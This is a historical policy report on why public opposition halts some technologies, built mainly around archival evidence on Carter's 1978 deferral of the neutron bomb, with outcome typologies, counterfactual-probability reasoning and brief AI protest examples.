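# Why public backlash stopped some technologies and not others: the neutron bomb, later cases, and frontier AI

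## What it means for public backlash to stop a technology

Public backlash is organized or widespread public opposition to a technology, such as a weapon, a power station, a crop or a piece of software. Its record is mixed. In April 1978 President Jimmy Carter deferred production of the neutron bomb, a small thermonuclear warhead that releases more of its energy as neutrons and less as blast, after ten months of public opposition and bargaining among the NATO allies. In late 1983 NATO began deploying new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, known as the Euromissiles, despite larger demonstrations than those against the neutron bomb. These cases raise the question of what public opposition contributes to such decisions and what other conditions it needs to have much effect.

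Whether opponents changed the outcome is a separate question from whether they were right, since a campaign can stop a useful technology or fail to stop a dangerous one. This report considers only the first question. Harrison (2023) made the same distinction in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, where he searched history for precedents for protest against AI and judged how well the protests worked, not whether their goals were desirable. One reader who broadly supports nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops and geoengineering replied that people can still learn from campaigns whose aims they think are mistaken.

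### Six outcomes

The governments, companies and universities that sponsor a technology rarely face a plain choice between going ahead and giving up. Most contested projects end in one of six ways:

- Cancelled: the sponsor ends the project. In 2020 the British government withdrew an algorithm that had assigned A-level (school-leaving) grades, a case that Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) include in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, a study of 43 disputes over AI systems.
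- Deferred: the sponsor postpones the decision and keeps the option of going ahead. Carter (1978), in *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*, left the "ultimate decision" for later and ordered new warheads that could still take the neutron components.
- Modified: the technology goes ahead in a changed form. Character.AI, a company that runs chatbots with invented personalities, restricted chats for minors and kept the service open.
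- Moved elsewhere: the technology goes ahead in another place or under another owner. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan ordered production of neutron warheads but kept them in the United States, according to *ERW*, a set of slides on a Stanford University website.
- Delayed until overtaken: the sponsor postpones, and some other development then settles the matter. The British geoengineering experiment SPICE postponed its test in 2011 to allow more consultation. When the team cancelled it in 2012, the lead scientist gave a conflict of interest over a patent as the reason.
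- Unaffected: Google kept Project Nimbus, its contract with the Israeli government, in spite of protests by its own employees.

Sociologists have their own typologies, which mostly classify what the protesters won. The best known, by William Gamson, classifies groups by whether their opponents came to accept them as a legitimate voice and whether they gained new advantages. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, a review of this research, warned that "success" is hard to define because members of one movement often want different things, observers judge the same result differently, and many consequences are unintended. For example, the Character.AI change could count as a win for a campaigner who wanted safer chatbots but not for one who wanted no companion chatbots at all. Asking what happened to the technology avoids some of these problems, but not all.

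Whether backlash stopped a technology can also depend on when one looks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* notes that Carter never cancelled the program outright, and that the weapon was back in the headlines in 1981. Germany's anti-nuclear movement seemed to have won in 2005, lost by the end of 2010 and won again in 2023. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, in office from 1998 to 2005, decided to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government reversed that decision and extended the plants' lifetimes in 2010, then returned to the phase-out after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Germany completed it in April 2023. A win may also not be fully carried out. Pi and colleagues describe a 2017 settlement that required Idaho to replace the formula behind its Medicaid care budgets, which the state had still not finished doing by 2026.

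Mustafa Suleyman, the AI entrepreneur, argues in *The Coming Wave* that broadly useful technologies eventually spread whatever societies do to contain them. Harrison grants that this may be true in the long run, but asks whether that means a year, a decade or three hundred years. A ten-year delay is a real result for anyone who wants time to prepare, even if the technology arrives afterwards.

Whether backlash stopped something also depends on whether the question is about a single project or a whole technology. In 1981 the new French government cancelled the reactors planned at Plogoff in Brittany, where local resistance had been stubborn. The national nuclear program shrank only slightly, and Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, a comparison of anti-nuclear movements in 18 countries, attributes even that reduction to expected overcapacity. The protesters may well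 have stopped the Plogoff plant, but they did not stop French nuclear power.

### Counterfactual influence

Suppose that a project dies after a protest. The protest may have killed it, or the project may have been dying already. Counterfactual influence is how much likelier an outcome became because of the protest, compared with no protest. Harrison defines it as a subtraction:

influence = P(project stops, given protest) − P(project stops, given no protest)

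If a project has a 40% chance of being cancelled without protest, perhaps because it is over budget, and a 70% chance with protest, the protest raises the chance by 30 percentage points, which is a large effect.

Even if protest makes cancellation more likely, a project cancelled under protest might well have been cancelled without it. Suppose that 40 of 100 projects would be cancelled without protest and 70 with it. Then at least 30 of the 70 cancellations, or about 43%, would not have happened without the protest. If protest never saves a project that would otherwise have been cancelled, the number is exactly 30, and a project cancelled under protest would more likely than not have been cancelled anyway.

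Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this second quantity the probability of necessity: the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, set out the limits on it. With p₀ for the chance of stopping without protest and p₁ for the chance with it, they come to:

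lower limit = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 43%

upper limit = (1 − p₀) / p₁ = 0.60 / 0.70 ≈ 86%

The upper limit assumes that protest stops all 60 healthy projects and also saves 30 of the 40 doomed ones, say because ministers refuse to look weak. Such stubbornness does happen, but hardly on that scale, so the true figure in this example should lie near the bottom of the range.

If protest raises the chance of cancellation from 5% to 35%, its influence is again 30 points, but at least about 86% of the projects cancelled under protest would have survived without it. The case that a campaign caused a cancellation is therefore much stronger when the project was otherwise likely to survive than when it was already likely to be cancelled, even if the campaign's influence was the same.

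Activists choose their targets, sometimes because a target already looks weak, and the events that bring people into the streets can also worry officials directly. The arithmetic above accounts for neither, because it assumes that protests are spread across projects at random, as a drug is assigned to patients in a trial. Good Authority's *Protests shape policy by shaping protesters* discusses the 2014 People's Climate March in New York. A few weeks after the march, the United States and China announced a climate agreement. The organizer Bill McKibben suggested that the march had helped, to which the article responds "Maybe."

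Harrison nonetheless estimates that protest had 30 to 60 points of influence over the halting of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment, and 10 to 30 over the end of SPICE. He gives it 30 to 50 for Europe's de facto moratorium on GM crops (when regulators approved no new crops although no law forbade it) and 1 to 15 for Sweden's abandonment of its nuclear weapons program. He calls these ranges confidence intervals, but they are his own judgments after a few hours' reading on each case, and he discloses that he has joined AI protests. The ranges are therefore more useful for ranking the cases than for measuring protest's influence.

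SPICE also shows that protest can have influence before it takes place. The team postponed its test partly because it expected opposition from campaign groups. The best-known open letter against the experiment came out later that day. A comparison of the project before and after the letter would miss that effect.

### Rival explanations

Researchers and campaigners offer several explanations for why some backlashes succeed. People outside the field tend to cite framing, which means describing an issue so that one feature, such as cruelty, cost or safety, dominates judgment. Those who stress framing think that opponents win when their description becomes the usual one. A Harvard Kennedy School teaching case on the neutron bomb recounts reports that Carter deferred it partly because he did not want to embrace a weapon that the public understood to "kill people but leave buildings intact." Harrison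 believes that injustice makes a stronger frame than risk. He notes that opponents of GM crops attacked the seed company Monsanto by name ("Monsatan") and spent little effort on the probability of harm.

Someone has to spread a frame, so other writers look at the media: how much coverage an issue gets, how hostile that coverage is, and what sets it off. Coverage often starts with a trigger event, which quickly raises public concern whether or not it is evidence about the technology. The Fukushima meltdown was evidence about nuclear reactors, but Harrison counts the cloning of Dolly the sheep and the outbreak of mad cow disease among the events that turned Europeans against GM crops in the late 1990s, though neither had anything to do with those crops.

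Protesters can form two kinds of alliance. One is a broad coalition of different groups, such as the one against SCoPEx, which ranged from the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, to Greenpeace. The other is an alliance with elite allies, people or bodies with formal power who take the protesters' side. In *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, one hypothesis Giugni and Yamasaki tested is that a movement changes policy only when it has powerful allies inside institutions.

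Elite division is open disagreement among the officials, legislators, experts or companies whose consent a deployment needs. The disagreement can be between parties, between a president and a legislature, or between national and regional governments. This is different from having an ally, because the people disagreeing may be arguing over money or strategy and care nothing for the protesters. As Kolb puts the argument, a movement facing a united elite is very unlikely to have much impact, while a split gives it a better chance.

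Political scientists who study institutions look at the rules under which people make these decisions. A veto point is a place in the process where one actor can stop a decision by refusing. Austria finished building its Zwentendorf nuclear plant in 1978, but a referendum that year prevented it from starting up. Kolb scores countries on six features that open the political process to challengers: relations between government and legislature, federalism, a second chamber, referendums, judicial review and the number of parties. Many scholars use the term political opportunity structure for the features of a political system that make it easier or harder for protest to be heard and acted on. An opening in the political process gives protesters access, but it is a veto point only if someone there can block the decision.

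On a more economic account, sponsors give way when retreat costs them little, when few customers want the product, or when a substitute is ready. Pi and colleagues conclude that these considerations can matter as much as a protest's visibility, or more. When the British government dropped the grading algorithm, it could use teachers' assessments instead. In São Paulo, the authorities defended face recognition in the metro partly by arguing that abandoning it would cost more than keeping it. In Harrison's reading, Operation Plowshare, an American project to use nuclear explosions for civilian work, ended mainly because it had lost its strategic rationale and had no commercial future, not because of public mobilization.

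Taken further, that reasoning leads to the sceptical view that protest gets credit for decisions made on other grounds. Kolb names James Jasper and Elizabeth Nichols as scholars who doubted that anti-nuclear protest had caused the cuts in nuclear programs. Even cases that look simple are open to this doubt. In 1995, within weeks of a Greenpeace boycott and after its sales had fallen, Shell gave up its plan to dispose of the Brent Spar oil installation at sea. Giugni still argues that one cannot rule out in advance that a third party, such as a politician, changed the company's mind. In *How social movements matter* (1999), he says the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 may likewise have been the work of the civil rights movement, of sympathetic or calculating politicians in Congress, or of both.

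These accounts can all be partly true. Researchers distinguish three ways protest might work. In a direct-effect model, the movement wins by its own strength. In an indirect-effect model, it changes public opinion or splits the elite, which then alters policy. In a joint-effect model, protest works only where an opportunity already exists. If the joint-effect model is right, an average across all protests will be misleading. For example, protest might add 50 points where the elite is split and nothing where it is united, and the average would describe neither situation.

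### Kinds of evidence

Memoranda, cables and minutes can show what officials knew, what they feared and in what order things happened. They are valuable because public explanations leave things out. In his statement, Carter tied the final decision on the neutron bomb to Soviet restraint and did not mention public opposition. But a memo in which an adviser worries about demonstrations doesn't show what the president would have done if there had been none.

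Researchers use matched comparisons to try to supply that missing case. Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, compared movements against nuclear power in four democracies, so that differences in the technology could not explain the different results. But four countries are too few to test half a dozen explanations, because several will fit equally well and no two countries differ in only one respect.

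Statistical studies cover more cases but use cruder measures. Some possible causes also occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In Kolb's data, for example, the countries where protesters were trying to keep nuclear power out altogether were also smaller, had more divided elites and showed more opposition to nuclear power in opinion polls. And scholars have mostly studied strong or successful movements, which biases the sample.

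Experiments are the best way to separate tangled causes. If researchers randomly assign people to read different descriptions of a technology, they can be fairly sure that the descriptions caused any difference in opinion. But nobody can randomly assign governments to face a mass movement, so an experiment can support the framing account's claim about the public but not its claim about government decisions.

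In studies of coded cases, researchers read the reports on many disputes and label each one by a common scheme that records who objected, how the sponsor answered and what changed. This helps them find patterns and combinations of conditions that a single history would not reveal. Pi and colleagues relied on press reports, official statements, regulators' findings and court documents, and stopped adding cases when they learned nothing more from new ones. A dispute that a company settled quietly is unlikely to be in such a set. The share of wins among the 43 cases is therefore not an estimate of how often people who contest an AI system get their way.

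## The neutron bomb, 1977–1978: what the archives show

Historians can now read much of what officials in Washington, Bonn and The Hague wrote while they argued over the neutron bomb, but still disagree about why Carter deferred production. Van Dijk (2015), in *Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis*, used Dutch, German and American papers and gave most weight to public aversion. Viola (2015), in *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*, relied on newly declassified files in the Carter presidential library and argued that Carter had lost faith in the weapon's military value.

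### The weapon and the military argument

An ordinary battlefield nuclear warhead of the 1970s worked by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, and did its damage mainly through blast and heat. It released about 5% of its energy as prompt radiation, the burst of neutrons and gamma rays at the moment of explosion. The neutron bomb used a small fission explosion to set off fusion, in which light atoms join and release fast neutrons. *The Neutron Warhead* (Vardamis, 1978), an article in the journal of the US Army War College, quoted a figure of about 80% for the share of the weapon's energy released as prompt radiation. That is probably a ceiling, because the fission trigger still released most of its own energy as blast and heat. Despite its name, the weapon was a warhead for the Lance missile, which had a range of about 75 miles, and for artillery shells with a range of about 20 miles.

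NATO planners wanted the neutron bomb to use against tanks. By American estimates, the Soviet bloc had an advantage of three or four to one in armor. A tank gives its crew some protection from blast and heat but very little from neutrons. Vardamis reported that a one-kiloton neutron warhead (the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons) would deliver about 8,000 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, to unprotected people within half a mile. Such a dose disables a person within minutes and kills within a day or two. A fission warhead could deliver the same dose at that distance only with a bigger explosion, which would wreck buildings far beyond the tanks. West Germans had reason to care about the difference. In one NATO war game, 355 simulated nuclear weapons went off within three days, 268 of them on West German soil, where they would have killed more than 1.5 million people.

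Supporters argued that Soviet commanders might doubt that NATO would fire weapons that destroyed the country it was defending, and that a weapon NATO might use would deter them better. Opponents also expected NATO to be readier to use it, and argued that this "lowered the nuclear threshold." Leaders who expected limited damage would be more willing to go from conventional to nuclear war, and nobody could be sure of stopping the war once it had turned nuclear. Senator Mark Hatfield, who led the opposition in the Senate, said that a more precise weapon brought "more temptation to use it."

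The usual reply was that only the president could release a nuclear weapon, and that the decision would be so grave that the type of weapon would hardly matter. Vardamis accepted this for Carter but was less sure it would hold for a future president whose allies were urging him to save a collapsing front.

Critics also doubted that the weapon would stop a tank attack. Herbert Scoville, a former deputy director of the CIA, pointed out that soldiers who received ten times a lethal dose could go on fighting for about half an hour. Those who received just a lethal dose could fight for several hours and might live for weeks. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, said in public that the weapon had "real advantages," but according to Viola, he told a White House committee in private in November 1977 that it was not militarily important. An administration can more easily give up a weapon that it considers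 only marginally useful.

### A newspaper article and a condition

American officials had briefed NATO governments on the weapon in 1976, and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance later told Carter that none had objected. On 6 June 1977 Walter Pincus revealed in the *Washington Post* that the budget of the Energy Research and Development Administration, which developed American nuclear weapons, contained money for a "neutron killer warhead." He wrote that it would be the first American battlefield nuclear weapon "specifically designed to kill people" with neutrons. Decades later Pincus told van Dijk that he had already been sceptical of battlefield nuclear weapons in Europe and was bothered that the government was about to produce a new one without public debate.

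Carter learned of the program from the press. Robert Hunter, who worked for Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, remembered that Brzezinski phoned him on a Sunday to ask what the weapon was, and that Brown asked Brzezinski much the same question the next morning. Hunter may be wrong about Brown, since Viola cites a study by the political scientist Vincent Auger according to which Brown knew about the warhead but did not expect a controversy.

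Within weeks people were describing it as the bomb that kills people and spares buildings. This was inaccurate, because the blast and heat would still have destroyed whatever was close to the explosion. Biddle's 1981 article *Neutron Bomb*, based on interviews with Pentagon officials, reported that the weapon was not the "clean" device the public imagined. But the description suggested that the people who wanted the weapon valued property above life, and Soviet propagandists called it the ultimate capitalist weapon.

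On 21 July the American ambassador to NATO wrote to Brzezinski that he hoped "patient explanations" would overcome the early press coverage. The same day Egon Bahr published an essay titled "Is humanity going mad?" in the magazine of West Germany's governing Social Democratic Party, the party of Chancellor Helmut Schmidt. He called the weapon "a symbol of the perversion of thought." Bahr was a leading figure in the party and the architect of West Germany's policy of reconciliation with the Soviet bloc. His essay gave opponents of the weapon a prominent ally inside the government that would have to accept most of the warheads.

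Opponents lost in the Senate, though narrowly at first. In a closed session, senators voted 43 to 42 to leave the production decision to the president, and on 13 July they voted 58 to 38 against removing the money. The law that Carter signed in August required him to certify that production was in the national interest before going ahead. Congress then had 45 days to block it, but only if both chambers agreed. Senators Edward Kennedy and Hubert Humphrey had wanted either chamber to be able to do so alone, which would have made production much easier to block.

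Van Dijk thinks Carter consulted the Europeans because he had to certify that America needed the weapon. It had no use outside NATO, so he could hardly certify this if the allies did not want it. Vance told him on 25 July that the allies would accept a production decision if the United States pressed them, but "would breathe easier if you should cancel." Carter had promised in his inaugural address to work toward eliminating nuclear weapons, and Brzezinski recalled that Carter did not want to look like "an ogre." The White House announced on 16 August that Carter would consult the allies before deciding.

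A few days after the deferral, Seymour Weiss, a former State Department official, said in the television broadcast *Carter and the Neutron Bomb* (The MacNeil/Lehrer Report) that under earlier presidents the United States had stationed some 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe without ever consulting its allies on whether to produce them.

### The bargaining

Schmidt did not want the decision to fall on West Germany. On 1 September he wrote to Carter that the alliance should not treat the weapon as a German-American matter. Later that month he told Brzezinski that the United States alone should decide on production, and that NATO should discuss deployment only afterwards. He added that West Germans would strongly resist being the only hosts, and that it would take two or three years for most of his coalition to support deployment.

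Schmidt had doubts about the weapon, but he also feared that Soviet-American arms talks would leave Western Europe exposed to Soviet medium-range missiles, especially the new SS-20. He was willing to accept neutron warheads if NATO first used them as a bargaining chip. Richard Burt, who covered the story for the *New York Times*, said in the same broadcast that European leaders wanted to be able to tell their critics that they did not much like the weapon but the Americans thought it important. Carter wanted the Europeans to ask for it openly. On 11 April 1978, the British government was still describing the issue in the House of Commons as "a political matter for the President alone to decide" (Hansard, *President Carter*).

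By November, American officials had given up on persuading the public. James Thomson and Victor Utgoff of the National Security Council staff wrote that production would bring heavy criticism that "no amount of public education" would mute. They warned that cancelling would also do Carter considerable political damage, especially in Congress, and thought that linking the weapon to arms control might ease the problem. On 16 November Carter's senior advisers agreed that the United States should produce the weapon, but only after West Germany agreed to deploy it.

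On 20 January 1978, West Germany's security cabinet agreed to accept the warheads if talks with the Soviet Union failed and West Germany was not the only country to receive them. The United States then proposed to its allies that it would announce production and offer not to deploy the weapon if the Soviet Union gave up the SS-20. Under this proposal, the allies would support the announcement and confirm that they were ready to accept the weapon if the Soviet Union refused.

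### The Dutch

Brzezinski had named Belgium and the Netherlands as the most suitable hosts after West Germany. Dutch opposition was strong and well organized. The Dutch Communist Party, which had lost five of its seven seats in the lower house in May 1977 and badly needed an issue, launched a campaign called "Stop the Neutron Bomb" in August. The campaign eventually collected 1.2 million signatures in a country of about 14 million people. In February 1978 the Council of Churches told the cabinet that the council's "no" to the bomb meant the churches would work harder to shape their members' consciences.

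Many officials agreed with the protesters. When the Dutch representative at NATO cabled home an allied argument that the weapon endangered civilians less than existing warheads did, someone at the foreign ministry wrote "nonsense" in the margin.

The Dutch government was weak. Dries van Agt's center-right coalition had taken office in December with 77 of the 150 seats, and three defectors were enough to defeat it. Six Christian Democrats in the coalition, later about ten, said they did not feel bound to support it. On 15 February the opposition introduced a motion asking the government to reject the neutron bomb publicly. The motion was at least partly an attempt to split the coalition. One of its sponsors, Bram Stemerdink, had argued against unilateral Dutch steps as defense minister a few months earlier.

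The cabinet settled on expressing "great concern" and leaving the decision to NATO. The new defense minister, Roelof Kruisinga, accepted this on 23 February and argued against the weapon in parliament the same day. He resigned on 3 March, citing moral objections. An American diplomat who knew him thought he may also have felt out of his depth and wanted a reason to leave. His colleagues complained that his resignation letter made it look as if they approved of the weapon, when most disliked it too.

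On 7 March Dutch officials told the West Germans that deployment on Dutch soil was out of the question. The next day the Dutch lower house passed a non-binding resolution asking the government to tell its allies that the majority opposed production. On 19 March, 50,000 people protested in Amsterdam, too late to affect the vote and on the same weekend that Carter changed his mind. If the campaign influenced him, it did so mostly through its earlier effect on Dutch politics.

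### The reversal

By mid-March the negotiators had found a way around the Dutch problem. NATO's secretary-general would announce the alliance's support at a meeting on 20 March, and governments that found this awkward, including the Dutch, would make no comment. Brzezinski, Vance and Brown took the compromise to Carter on the weekend of 18 March, and he rejected it, objecting that there was still no clear evidence that anyone would deploy the weapons once the United States had produced them.

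Carter's advisers were shocked, and Brzezinski later took some of the blame for not keeping the president better informed. In Burt's account, officials below cabinet level had kept working on a plan Carter had never liked, and in mid-March he realized it was about to commit him to production. Historians cannot fully reconstruct that weekend. Carter's complete diary was still closed when Viola did his research in 2014. The *Preface* to a State Department volume of official documents on the Carter years listed the companion volume on European security as still to come.

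Carter was leaning toward outright cancellation. At the end of March he sent Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, to tell the West Germans. Christopher met Schmidt on 31 March and reported, in the State Department's *Telegram from the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, that Schmidt took the news calmly but insisted that Bonn had "totally agreed" with Washington before 20 March, including on eventual deployment in West Germany. When Christopher asked whether a negative decision might still influence Soviet behavior, Schmidt replied by asking what Carter had gained from cancelling the B-1 bomber the year before.

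The *New York Times* then reported that Carter had decided against production. The weapon's supporters in Congress objected, while 62 members of the House signed a letter urging him to keep to his decision. Burt believed that Carter's advisers used the German anxiety and the objections in Congress to move him from cancellation to postponement. The result was Carter's statement of 7 April, which kept the option open. This last step was a partial victory for the weapon's supporters, and protesters against the weapon played no part in it.

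### Why one refusal was enough

By then each government's consent depended on somebody else's:

| Government | Position in March 1978 |
|---|---|
| United States | Would produce if the allies committed themselves to deployment |
| West Germany | Would deploy if arms talks failed and at least one other ally also took the weapon |
| Netherlands | Would stay silent about a NATO announcement, but would not host the weapon |
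| Belgium | Had made no public commitment; officials privately expected deployment if talks failed |
| Denmark | Allowed no nuclear weapons on its territory in peacetime |

If the Netherlands refused, Belgium was the only obvious country left that could satisfy West Germany's condition. American officials had reported on 4 March that it would now be difficult for the Belgians to come out in support. Without a second host, West Germany was not committed to taking the weapon, and Carter would not produce it without that commitment.

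The Dutch refusal was enough only because Belgium was also hesitating. Suppose each country had an independent 50% chance of agreeing. The Dutch refusal would then have cut the chance that at least one agreed from 75% to 50%, or lower if it made Belgian politicians more reluctant to accept the weapon.

The order of decisions also mattered. Carter wanted the allies to commit before he decided on production, while Schmidt wanted the production decision first. The Dutch resolution did not bind even the Dutch cabinet, and no Dutch body had a legal say over American production, but Carter's request for advance commitments gave the likely host countries an effective veto. Reagan ordered production in 1981 without asking any ally for a commitment, so the Dutch had no request to refuse.

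Van Dijk found no evidence that Carter ever singled out the Dutch as the reason he changed his mind. He concludes that support was weak in many countries and weakest in the Netherlands, and that Carter reacted to this general lack of support.

### Were the allies ready?

A memorandum of 20 March seems to contradict this account. In it Reginald Bartholomew, a member of Brzezinski's staff, urged his boss to persuade Carter not to reverse course. Handwritten notes on the memorandum record that the West Germans, and even the doubtful Dutch and Danes, had said "we were ready to do it." Senator Sam Nunn, the weapon's leading supporter in the Senate, said in April that the allies had been "ready to sign up." If that is right, public opposition had failed by the middle of March, and Carter stopped the weapon on his own.

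The note is good evidence that the allies would have gone along with the package. But it records what staff members had heard second-hand, on a paper meant to win an argument with the president. It is also unclear what "it" referred to. For the Dutch, being ready most likely meant keeping quiet while the secretary-general spoke. On the same day, the Norwegian representative at NATO told his Dutch colleague that, if parliament had asked, his government would have said it did not support possible deployment. Burt thought the Dutch and Norwegian governments were probably relieved by the deferral. In *Enhanced Radiation Weapons*, Owen recalls writing in 1978, as British foreign secretary, that postponement was "absolutely right."

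So Nunn could be right that the allies had accepted the package, and Carter that it did not contain the commitment he wanted. The package was vague because several governments were unwilling to defend the weapon to their voters. This is the most direct effect of public opposition on the result that the documents show.

### Other explanations

Hunter put most of the blame on the West German government. In a 2005 interview he recalled Carter asking its foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, whether his country was prepared to deploy the weapon. Genscher said it would do so only if the Dutch did, and Carter concluded that the Germans were not prepared either. In Hunter's view, Schmidt then let Carter take the blame.

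The American record of Carter's meeting with Genscher on 4 April partly supports him. Carter asked "Would you do it alone?" and Genscher could only repeat the official position. Brzezinski told Genscher, "You are avoiding the problem." But Carter had rejected the package more than two weeks earlier, so the conversation cannot explain the rejection. Hunter also told other interviewers that the missing ally was Belgium. And the West Germans had lobbied the Norwegian, Belgian and Dutch governments for the package. When Schmidt asked Christopher which allies had reservations, Christopher named the Netherlands, Norway, Denmark and Belgium, and said that Washington did not count West Germany among them.

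Schmidt probably overstated how early he had agreed. *Support for Carter* (1978), a Reuters report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reports that he told parliament in April that Bonn had informed Washington six months earlier that it would accept the weapons. But according to van Dijk, West Germany's security cabinet had not yet settled its position in October. The conditional offer came in January. Schmidt and Carter were both trying to avoid sole responsibility for an unpopular weapon, and Schmidt was more successful. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* on a mid-April telephone call records Schmidt telling Carter that parliament had endorsed both their positions by a majority of fifteen, larger than his usual one.

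The Soviet Union tried to stop the weapon. It called on its allies in the West to oppose it, and East Germany gave money to the Dutch campaign. The CIA later calculated that a program like the Soviet one would cost the American government more than $100 million. Van Dijk could not tell what this was based on and thought it looked high. He cites a historian's estimate that East Germany spent about half a million guilders (about $250,000 at the time) on opposing the weapon, of which the Dutch Communists received about a fifth. The two figures measure different things, since the CIA estimated what a similar program would cost the United States and the East German figure leaves out Soviet spending, but the CIA's figure is 400 times as large.

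Both the CIA and the Dutch security service thought the popular opposition in the Netherlands was genuine. Opposition also varied too much between countries for Soviet effort to be the main cause. On 28 March the Dutch ambassador in Moscow reported that the Soviet government was disappointed with the response in West Germany and Belgium, where the agitation had not caught on as it had in the Netherlands. The communists supplied organizers and some money, but these were much more effective where churches, Social Democrats and many officials already opposed the bomb.

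Soviet involvement also made it harder for Washington to back down. In February Vance wrote to the Dutch foreign minister that abandoning the weapon because the Soviets had chosen to exploit the issue would not help. Brzezinski thought Carter had to go ahead or he would look soft. The Soviet campaign therefore probably lost the opponents some support in the White House, though it helped them in the Netherlands.

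Another explanation is the influence of Andrew Young, the American ambassador to the United Nations, who was close to Carter and opposed the weapon. In 2014 both Brown and Burt told van Dijk that Young's opposition had been crucial to the decision. Yet when an interviewer asked about Young in April 1978, Burt, then a reporter, said he was "not too sure" there was anything to the story and that Carter's thinking about the allies mattered most. Burt's doubts at the time deserve more weight than his recollection 36 years later. Brown is a better witness, since he was one of the three who took the package to Carter. Young may well have encouraged Carter to do what he already wanted. With a UN special session on disarmament about to begin, Young also had reason to fear how a decision to produce the weapon would look abroad.

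### What the press did

*Press and the Neutron Bomb* (Whitman 1983), the Harvard teaching case, follows the administration's attempts to limit the damage. Its main lesson is that officials must manage the press as carefully as the other parts of their environment. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Harvard study also concluded that the reports that followed the *Post* story led to the political storm in the United States and the mass protests in Europe. Brown similarly said that without Pincus's articles the military would have deployed the warheads "and nobody would have noticed."

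As early as 1959, *U.S. News & World Report* called the neutron bomb a "death ray" that would kill people and leave buildings undamaged. Congress debated the weapon openly in the early 1960s, but no movement comparable to that of 1977–1978 followed. Van Dijk's explanation is that the arms agreements of the early 1970s had led many people to expect an end to the arms race, so a new nuclear weapon came as a shock.

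American opinion also moved slowly. In August 1977, after two months of headlines about killer warheads, Americans still favored building the weapon by 44% to 37%. Opposition reached 47% only in 1978. These polls do not support Van Dijk's claim that American opinion quickly turned against the weapon. In the United States, the coverage seems to have affected politicians before it persuaded the public.

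The administration was slow to offer its own description of the weapon. Vardamis pointed out that the Pentagon could just as truthfully have called its "enhanced radiation weapon" a "reduced blast" warhead. The American embassy in Rome did better for a while, encouraging Italian newspapers to write of a "new tactical ordnance" because the phrase drew attention away from the radiation.

Martin Linsky used Whitman's case, along with five others, in a book on the press and federal policy. According to *Impact*, the Kirkus Reviews review of the book, he found that, with a few exceptions, press attention can speed up a decision or change how officials reach it but does not change its content. The neutron bomb case seems to show how changing the process can change the content too. Pincus's story turned a routine budget item into a choice that the president and a dozen allied governments had to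 make in public, and several of them were not prepared to do so.

### Carter's doubts and the public's

Viola rejects the two usual explanations for the deferral, Carter's moral qualms and European resistance. He has a good case on the first. In July 1977 Carter said that all nuclear weapons were horrible and that this one was neither more nor less immoral than the rest. Viola thinks Carter changed his mind about the weapon's usefulness. That same month Carter had written to a House committee chairman that it would help deter an attack. Five days after writing, he told the Italian prime minister that using it might lead to escalation, perhaps to strategic weapons, and that he found it frightening. In Viola's reading, Carter had decided by the spring of 1978 that the risk of escalation outweighed the deterrent value.

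Viola's case against European resistance as an explanation is weaker, partly because of his own evidence. In the diary entry he cites from the spring of 1978, Carter wanted to cancel without looking weak to allies "who don't want it anyhow." Viola also writes that Carter's position shifted as the allies resisted. On 2 August 1978, four months after the deferral, Carter told Brzezinski in a memorandum that he would be willing to produce and deploy the weapons "if Europeans will commit to accept them." Carter would have had no reason to write that to his own adviser if he had decided that the weapon was useless.

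The two historians disagree less than they seem to. Viola writes that Carter thought the political disadvantages outweighed the military advantages. Most of the political disadvantages came from the public reaction that van Dijk describes, while Carter's and Brown's doubts about the weapon made its military advantages look small. If either man had thought the defense of Europe depended on it, Carter might well have accepted the vague package of March 1978.

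The case for a large counterfactual influence rests mainly on the state of the program before 6 June 1977. NATO's experts supported it, no ally had objected, and President Carter did not know that it existed. If nobody had made an issue of it, the warheads would very probably have gone into production. Some doubt remains, because Carter also cancelled the B-1 that June and might have turned against the neutron bomb on his own, but only if an official had told him about it.

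This evidence concerns the whole reaction, from the first headlines to the vote in The Hague. The effect of any one part is much harder to determine. The Dutch campaign clearly narrowed what the Dutch government could do. It is uncertain whether Carter would have accepted the package if the Dutch had been willing hosts, because he disliked the weapon and might have found another objection.

The reaction also did not stop all work on the weapon. Carter had left room for the neutron components in the new warheads, and Viola found that the administration was already producing the parts but had not assembled them. In March 1980 Carter told Franz Josef Strauss, the conservative premier of Bavaria, that the United States was "still building the neutron bomb," including the containers for its tritium, the heavy hydrogen used as fusion fuel.

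## The same weapon and the same allies, 1979–1987

After Carter deferred the neutron warhead, the weapon, the alliance and most of the opponents did not change, so the next few years were almost a second test of public opposition. In 1981 Reagan revived the warhead. Between 1979 and 1983 NATO also pushed through another set of unpopular nuclear weapons, despite much larger protests. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and kept adding SS-20 missiles, and governments changed in Washington, London and Bonn. But enough stayed the same to help explain why the opponents had done so well in 1978.

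### Reagan builds the neutron warhead

In February 1981 Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, told reporters that the United States would "very probably" want to deploy neutron weapons in Europe. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the allies were reluctant to reopen the question because they remembered their experience with Carter and were already struggling to win support for the Euromissiles. Reagan (1981), in *Diary Entry*, noted on 31 July that Alexander Haig, the secretary of state and a former NATO commander, was also worried about the European reaction. Reagan decided to build the warheads but not deploy them. He did not plan to announce this, but he expected it to leak. If it did, he planned to say that Carter had already had the key part made and stored separately, so "We're just putting them together."

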